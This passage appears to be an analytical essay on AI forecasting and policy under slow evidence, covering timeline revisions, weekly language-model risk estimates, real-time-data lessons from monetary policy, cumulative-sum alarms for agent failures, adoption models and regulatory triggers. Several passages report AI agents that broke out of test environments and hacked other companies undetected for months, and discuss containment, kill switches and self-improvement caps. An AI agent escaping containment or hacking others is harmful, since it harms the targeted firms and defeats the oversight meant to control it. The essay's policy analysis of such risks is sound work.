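Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that people updated too far. He largely endorsed METR's findings at first, but later concluded that the assessment had not ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power. In a model he borrows from Redwood Research's Ryan Greenblatt, experiments with twice the expected computing power would make progress 1.24 times as fast without any extra help from AI. This is a real gap in the evidence, but if the effects multiply,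 a twofold acceleration would still have a factor of 1.6 left to explain.

His stronger argument is about the size of the uplift Anthropic's staff reported. In Greenblatt's model, if AI made each researcher seven times faster, the company should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up about 40% of their team to keep the newest AI rather than go back to GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies an uplift of only about 1.3x. The comparison understates the total effect of AI, because GPT-5.2 was already useful, but 1.3x is still hard to reconcile with 12x.

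Naam reaches a similar conclusion from task data inside OpenAI and Google, where 80% time horizons were more than 100 times shorter than *AI 2027* had projected. He also found that the gap at OpenAI grew between June and October. These data don't show what is happening at Anthropic, which has not published comparable figures. Ten days after the November revision, Kinniment and colleagues reported rapid improvement in public models as well, though their results don't establish how much of the improvement AI itself caused.

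Tadepalli also points out that METR's report concerns the automation of AI research. It provides almost no evidence about whether systems that can automate that research would still struggle in fields with little data. The forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher should therefore have moved more than the forecast for AI that can do all white-collar work.

Some of the people who updated their forecasts in November were probably catching up with evidence that was already available. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) asks what they had expected a report from inside Anthropic to say, given what the company had already claimed about its pace. He thinks they should have updated months earlier, but worries that some went too far and now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the default. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

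Forecasters were right to move substantially towards earlier dates, because the result was improbable under the old model and METR had access to internal data. Going above 50% for 2027 requires trusting the 1.7x figure more than METR's range supports. A forecaster who did so on 10 November should have moved part of the way back after OpenAI's report eight days later. Tadepalli calls people's updates "suspiciously asymmetric", and checking who revised in both directions that month would be a fair way to test this.

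### Weekly risk estimates by language models

Human panels take weeks to survey. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which asks four leading language models for new estimates every week. Each model searches the web, reads what it finds and submits its probabilities with a short explanation, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). AIRO then takes the median. At launch, its estimates for an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity were mostly higher than those LEAP's experts had given to a similar question in the spring:

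| Deadline | AIRO, 10 September 2026 | LEAP experts, May–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

The individual models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. With such a spread, replacing one model can move the median without any new evidence about risk. If the four forecasts were 1.5%, 5%, 7% and 7.5%, the median would be 6%. Replacing the model that gave 7.5% with one that gives 3% would lower the median to 4%. AIRO selects its models by their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), so replacements will happen regularly. Running the old and new models side by side for some weeks would separate this effect from real updates.

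The four models at launch came from two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, so they may share errors. They also have access to published forecasts, including LEAP's. Averaging AIRO with the expert panel would therefore count some evidence twice.

The institute trusts the models mainly because one matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark in July 2026. The benchmark uses questions about future events and scores the forecasts once the outcomes are known. In the 2022 tournament, human forecasters' accuracy on such questions showed no link to their views about long-run risk, so the model's benchmark result may not carry over to forecasts of catastrophes.

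Forecasters won't learn much about the risk of a catastrophe by waiting to see whether one happens. The chance of ten years without one is 99.9% if the true risk is 0.01% a year, and 90% if it is 1% a year. Ten such years would therefore be only 1.1 times as likely under the lower risk, although the two risks differ by a factor of 100.

AIRO's updating is much easier to check. Asking the same model the same question several times on one day would show how much of the weekly movement is noise. With many questions, researchers could also compare how much the forecasts moved with how much their uncertainty fell, as Augenblick and Rabin did for human forecasters.

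Another test will be possible on 10 March 2027. In September the models' median forecast for the highest ECI score on that date was 176. They also estimated that if capabilities reached the 75th percentile of their forecasts, the risk of a catastrophe by 2030 would be 1.42 times as high, which would raise AIRO's figure from 0.47% to about 0.67%. If the score reaches the 75th percentile and there has been no other important news, AIRO should show about 0.67% in March. If it shows 0.5% or 2% instead, the models either mispredicted how they would update or responded to something else, which should appear in their written explanations.

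## Deciding before the slow evidence is in

Central banks set interest rates using figures that statistical offices will later revise, so economists have studied how much early data can distort a decision. The best-known case concerns the Taylor rule, a formula that the economist John Taylor proposed in 1993 for the interest rate that the US Federal Reserve controls:

recommended rate = 1 + 1.5 × inflation + 0.5 × output gap

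The output gap is the percentage difference between what the economy produces and what it could produce at normal capacity. If inflation is 3% and output is 2% below capacity, the formula gives 4.5%.

The formula closely matched the rates that the Federal Reserve set between 1987 and 1992, but only when calculated with revised data. In *Monetary Policy Rules Based on Real-Time Data*, a 1997 working paper published as a journal article in 2001, Orphanides recalculated it with the estimates that Federal Reserve staff had at the time. The difference between the two versions had a standard deviation of 0.58 percentage points and reached almost two points. Assuming that the rate would stay the same would have predicted it better than applying the formula to the data available at the time.

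Waiting a few months would not have solved the problem, because the recommendation for a given quarter could still change over the following year. These changes had a standard deviation of 0.67 points and were as large as 1.7 points.

Revised data can also mislead people about past decisions. On the figures available in 1992, the Federal Reserve kept rates above the rule that year. The recovery later looked much stronger, and on the revised figures rates had been below the rule. Some observers explained this gap as a response to unusual financial strains, although it appeared only after the data were revised.

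### When uncertain data justify smaller steps

A policymaker should react less to a noisy figure. Suppose the first estimate puts output 2% below capacity. If the output gap averages zero and the estimate's error varies as much as the gap does, the best guess is a gap of −1%, and the Taylor rule implies an interest rate cut of half a point rather than a full point. If the staff have already made this adjustment, the policymaker should react to their estimate in full, because halving it again would count the same uncertainty twice.

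Uncertainty about the policy's effect is a separate reason for caution. Suppose a full step would close a gap exactly on average, but the standard deviation of its effect is half the average effect. If the harm from a miss grows with the square of the miss, the best step is 1/(1 + 0.5²), or 80%, of the full one.

Orphanides (2002) argues that US policy in the 1970s, when inflation was high, was consistent with a systematic, forward-looking rule that reacts strongly to economic data. He also found that policy in the two decades before 2002 was broadly consistent with versions of the Taylor rule that react less strongly. This fits the case for smaller steps, though inflation could have fallen for other reasons.

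The argument for small steps assumes that doing too much is about as harmful as doing too little, which often isn't true of safeguards. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 million and would prevent a $50 million loss that has a 10% probability. The expected saving is $5 million, so the policymaker should adopt it even though it has a 90% chance of proving unnecessary. If half the safeguard costs half as much and prevents half the loss, it gives only half the net benefit. Some half-measures give even less. For example, cutting three of a test environment's four internet connections may barely slow an AI agent down.

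### An alarm that adds up small signals

A policymaker who watches a monthly figure needs a rule for when to stop putting high values down to chance. The statistician E. S. Page proposed one for factory inspection in 1954, the cumulative-sum alarm. It keeps a running total:

new total = old total + this month's figure − reference value, or zero if that is negative

The alarm goes off when the total reaches a threshold. The reference value usually lies halfway between the normal level and the level that would be worrying.

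Suppose a company's AI agents do a million tasks a month and normally cause 10 serious failures. The company wants to know if the average has risen to 14, so the reference value is 12. In this invented series, the average does rise to 14 at the start of July:

| | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul | Aug | Sep | Oct | Nov | Dec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 10 | 13 | 14 | 9 | 8 | 11 | 15 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 13 | 15 |
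| Total | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 10 | 13 |

No single month after June looks alarming. September has 14 failures, no more than March had when nothing was wrong, but by September the total has reached 5.

A low threshold catches the change sooner but also reacts to chance. The last two columns below are approximate long-run averages, assuming that monthly counts vary around their average with a standard deviation of 3:

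| Threshold | Alarms in this series | Average time between false alarms | Average number of monthly figures needed to detect the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | False alarm in March, real one in July | 16 months | 2.2 |
| 5 | September | 44 months | 3.2 |
| 10 | November | 37 years | 5.6 |

Raising the threshold from 3 to 10 makes false alarms about 28 times rarer and detection about two and a half times slower. The delay is worth accepting if a false alarm means shutting down a service, but not if it means asking an engineer to read some logs. A company could use both thresholds, with a minor response at 3 and a more disruptive one at 10.

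A reporting lag adds to the detection delay. If each month's count is complete only three months later, the threshold of 5 triggers the alarm at the end of December, six months after the rise. At the current doubling time of 3.6 months, the time horizon of the best models would have roughly tripled by then.

The company could instead use early counts. If 60% of failures are on record by the end of the month, the early count averages 6 in normal times and 8.4 after the rise. The reference value must then drop from 12 to 7.2, or the alarm would almost never go off. Even with the right value, detection takes longer, because the gap between the two averages has shrunk to about the size of the random variation in the counts.

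Counting more frequent events often works better. If near misses are ten times as common as serious failures and rise in step with them, their monthly average goes from 100 to 140, while chance moves the count by only about 10. One month's count would then usually be enough to show the rise.

### The case for and against waiting for proof

This kind of alarm cannot help with a catastrophe that has never happened. Governments then have to choose between acting too early and waiting too long, which the *International AI Safety Report* calls the evidence dilemma.

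When the report's first edition came out in January 2025, "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were new and their implications uncertain. By the autumn, millions of people used them every day, so Bengio and colleagues published the first of several shorter Key Updates between the annual editions. These updates get findings to policymakers sooner, but they can't speed up a productivity trial or reveal an unreported incident.

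In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue against requiring proof of harm before regulating. They write that a high standard of evidence leads governments to neglect risks that are hard to measure or have no precedent. Companies also hold much of the evidence and can choose what to disclose. They point out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They mainly propose that governments first adopt rules that produce evidence, such as duties to document and report.

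This argument is strongest for rules that are cheap and useful even if the risk turns out to be small, as reporting duties usually are. It is much weaker for a ban, because bad-faith demands for evidence in some other industries don't show that the evidence on AI would support one. California's AI safety law, SB 53, follows the evidence-first approach. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), the law aims to ease the dilemma by generating evidence for later policies. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the reasoning behind them, and government bodies get powers to check their claims.

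The case against early rules is that they have downsides which are also hard to see. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, cites a study of medical implants in which patenting fell by 35% after it appeared that product liability might be extended. Patents are only a rough measure of useful innovation, but patients would never know which implants they had missed. Gans also argues that tests before release mostly find direct effects. A chatbot may make school assessment harder at first and still improve learning once teachers have adapted, so a regulator who sees only the first effect may block something useful.

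Early rules can also lock in a poor measurement. If a law passed in 2025 had based its threshold on SWE-bench Verified, it would have been tied to a benchmark that OpenAI abandoned in February 2026 because of flawed and leaked problems. A legislature can reduce this danger by stating the purpose in the law and letting an agency choose and replace the tests.

### Two models of how fast to adopt AI

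Economists have studied how quickly society should adopt a technology while still learning about its harms, and two of the main models lead to nearly opposite recommendations.

In Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, a new technology grows more productive faster than the old one but may cause a disaster. If it is dangerous, the disaster arrives at a random time, and some industries that have adopted the technology by then can't give it up. The longer nothing happens, the less likely it is that the technology is dangerous:

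odds of danger after *t* years = initial odds × e^(−λt)

where λ is the yearly rate at which a disaster arrives if there is going to be one. In their example, the initial probability is 20% and λ is 0.05, which means an average wait of 20 years. After 20 quiet years the probability is down to 8%, and after 40 years to 3%.

An industry should adopt the technology once the yearly gain exceeds the expected loss from being unable to switch back. In the example, damages range from one to five times an industry's output, and half of the adopters can't switch back. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology's productivity grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%. Faster progress slows adoption because the damage grows with the technology's power. Faster progress also makes the distant future more valuable, so a short delay matters less. When damages are small compared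 with output, faster growth instead justifies more adoption.

These long delays result partly from the example's assumption that the new technology is no better than the old one at first, so almost nothing is lost by waiting in the early years. If it started out 30% better, the model's formula implies that a few of the least dangerous industries should adopt it immediately.

The crucial assumption, however, is that society learns at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans calls this "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, in which society discovers harms only through use. In his two-period model, each unit of adoption brings a benefit and, if AI is harmful, a larger amount of damage. Under learning by doing, the chance of discovering a real harm in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted AI.

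The table applies Gans's model to invented numbers. The benefit is 1, the damage is 4 and the second period counts 90% as much as the first. Lab tests would find a real harm half the time. Without learning, full adoption is best if the probability of harm is below 25%, and no adoption is best if it is higher.

| Best adoption in the first period | 20% probability of harm | 26% probability of harm |
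|---|---|---|
| No learning | 100% | 0% |
| Learning by doing, reversible | 100% | 100% |
| Learning by doing, irreversible | 69% | 47% |
| Lab learning, reversible | 100% | 0% |
| Lab learning, irreversible | 0% | 0% |

At a 26% probability of harm, reversible adoption loses 0.04 on average in the first period. But it also gives a 74% chance of finding that AI is harmless and gaining 1 in the second period, which is worth 0.67 today, so the information justifies the early loss. If lab tests can supply the information and adoption is permanent, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, waiting for the tests is better even when the expected immediate gain is positive.

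The advice therefore depends on whether people have to use AI to discover a given harm, and whether they can stop using it after discovering the harm. Testers can learn a lot about an agent's hacking ability in an isolated environment, while the effect of companion chatbots on teenagers' friendships may appear only after years of ordinary use. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but not one that people have downloaded. The case for delay is strong for a downloadable model with strong hacking skills, because testers can learn a lot about those skills before release and nobody can recall the model afterwards. A hosted tool for summarising contracts is much closer to Gans's reversible case.

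Both models also assume that society notices a disaster or a warning sign without delay. Suppose everybody adopts AI in Gans's first period, and the prior probability of harm is 20%. If any harm would be noticed immediately and none appears, the probability should fall to zero. But if only half of real harms become public by the end of the period, it should fall only to 11%. A reporting lag slows learning by doing, so wide adoption is less valuable as an experiment unless somebody is also collecting good incident data.

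Two other proposals lie between full release and a pause. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, recommend that the regulator choose between immediate release and a limited trial, then use the results of any trial to decide whether to release the system publicly or withdraw it. Gans (2024), in *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, also favours small experiments over a pause, to find harms while the damage can still be limited.

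*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines learning by waiting with learning by deploying. Some side effects appear only after a technology has been in wide use for a certain time, so neither a long wait nor a rapid rollout alone would reveal them. The paper recommends an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how much a company may scale up in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. The regulator sets the cap at the path it would choose itself, given what it knows. A company with private evidence of danger may choose to go more slowly.

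They prove that this policy gives the best guaranteed result across all the ways the company might learn and many of the preferences it might have. The proof assumes that the regulator can measure and enforce the scale of deployment and has worked out the right path. Neither is easy for AI, particularly when companies use unreleased models internally.

### Harm, capability or forecast as a trigger

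A government or company can commit in advance to act when some trigger occurs. The trigger can be an observed harm, a measured capability or a forecast.

Observed harm is the hardest evidence to dispute, but it arrives last. In response to the 2026 break-ins, for example, Governor Gavin Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) on 18 September, about two months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in and five months after the earliest known cases. The order mentions AI agents that hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months, and apparent attempts by individuals to use AI to make biological weapons.

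The order gave the state's Government Operations Agency until 16 November to recommend changes to the law, including independent inspectors inside AI companies, a "kill switch" for the most advanced models and a wider definition of reportable incidents. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that the kill switch had been part of a bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. The order also set 2027 deadlines for carrying out existing laws, but it did not itself change any safety rules for AI companies.

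The recommendations came out on 18 November, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They would let the state set baseline standards, order an emergency shutdown and cap "recursive self-improvement", in which AI models design their own successors without human input. Seven months after the earliest known break-ins, the incidents had led to detailed proposals but no new legal duty for AI companies.

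The break-ins showed directly that test environments can fail, which supports the plan's calls for stricter containment and wider incident reporting. They provide little evidence about recursive self-improvement, so the plan's proposal on that has to rest on forecasts and data about AI research. A reliable shutdown power could also help people learn from use, because it makes adoption easier to reverse. But it can't undo a theft of data or stop copies of a model running on other people's computers.

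A capability trigger can work before any harm occurs. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released models with extra safeguards against biological or chemical weapons. According to Bengio and colleagues, the companies could neither prove that the models were dangerous nor rule it out. Requiring companies to show that a model is safe lets them act without waiting for an attack. But crude tests can rarely rule out danger, so this approach can also lead to unnecessary restrictions.

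Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, object that capability scores are only inputs to a risk estimate, because the scores leave out who would misuse the capability, against which targets and with what defences in the way. They propose that developers model the whole path from capability to harm, and that regulators compare the resulting probabilities with limits set in advance. Those probabilities would be a better basis for a decision, but some would come from expert judgement, and a company that wants to release a model has a reason to prefer low ones. The proposal therefore includes independent audits.

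A capability trigger also has to allow for the time that a response takes:

trigger level = dangerous level × 2^(−(test delay + response time) / doubling time)

Suppose a capability becomes dangerous at a time horizon of 160 hours, tests take one month and a safeguard takes six months to install. The trigger for starting installation should then be about 42 hours if the doubling time is 3.6 months, or 80 hours if it is the older figure of seven months. The trigger therefore depends on a forecast of the speed of progress, and someone has to revise it when the trend changes.

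Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress explicitly allows for forecasts, since it is met if a doubling of the pace of progress is either observed or expected. On 10 November 2026, the company announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall pace and what it expected from future models rather than the observed effects of its current ones. METR's estimate five days earlier had been about twofold, with a wide range, so a trigger that required clear observation might have led to months of argument about the data.

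But a forecast is easier to skew than a measurement. Anthropic makes the forecast, holds most of the evidence and decides how to respond. It could have forecast slower progress with as little outside scrutiny. An outside body such as METR can check the reasoning only if it sees the internal data, and the public can check much less. A trigger based on a forecast is more trustworthy if the company records the forecast and the method beforehand, and if an outsider can declare that the condition has been met.

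As an experiment, Anthropic has also started to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, which aims to make AI more capable. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the wait on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Two weeks is enough for a first round of tests, since METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a time horizon. It is far too short for evidence like the April break-ins, which Anthropic took about three months to find. The wait will be more useful if the company decides in advance which results would extend it.

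### A procedure for policymakers

The first step is to work out how high the estimated risk must be to justify acting. If a safeguard costs $1 million and would prevent a $20 million loss, it is worth adopting when the probability of that loss is above 5%. Suppose the current estimate is 12%, and the most reassuring result from next spring's survey would lower it to 8%. A policymaker has no reason to wait for the survey, because the decision would be the same. If the estimate is 6% and the survey could lower it to 3%, waiting may be sensible, provided little can go wrong in the meantime.

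The next step is to write down, before each release, the expected figure and the result that would change the decision. An agency that has just introduced containment checks for AI agents might record the following in December 2026. (The numbers are invented.)

| Evidence | Expected figure | Result that would change the policy | Review date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next leading model's score on a hacking test | 70% | Above 85%: require checks before internal use too | Two weeks after the model's release |
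| Share of firms using agents without supervision, surveyed in March | 20% | Above 35%: extend the checks to smaller developers | August 2027 |
| Serious incidents in January to March, corrected for late reports | 12 | Below 5, with no fall in use: consider lighter checks | End of June 2027 |

Each review date depends on how long the evidence takes to arrive. In the earlier reporting triangle, about half of a quarter's incidents were public when the quarter ended, and nearly 90% were public three months later. A review of the January-to-March incidents at the start of April would rely heavily on the correction for late reports, while one at the end of June would rely mostly on actual reports. A fixed annual review would be too late for the hacking score and might take place when the incident count is least complete.

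The agency should also decide what happens if a figure never appears. If a company doesn't publish its hacking score, the agency could keep the stricter rule until it does, so that withholding a bad result brings no advantage. If a survey is late for reasons unrelated to its findings, the agency can postpone the review.

Some evidence will arrive between reviews. A cumulative-sum alarm on near misses, or a serious incident of a kind nobody had listed, should prompt an early review but need not automatically lead to a new rule. If it did, the most widely reported incident of the month would tend to set the policy.

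Finally, the agency should save a copy of the data and its reasons on the day of each decision. Otherwise someone may later judge the containment checks by the completed incident record, which the agency didn't have when it decided, as observers judged 1992 interest rates by revised figures. Comparing the copy with later figures will also show which early figures to trust less next time.
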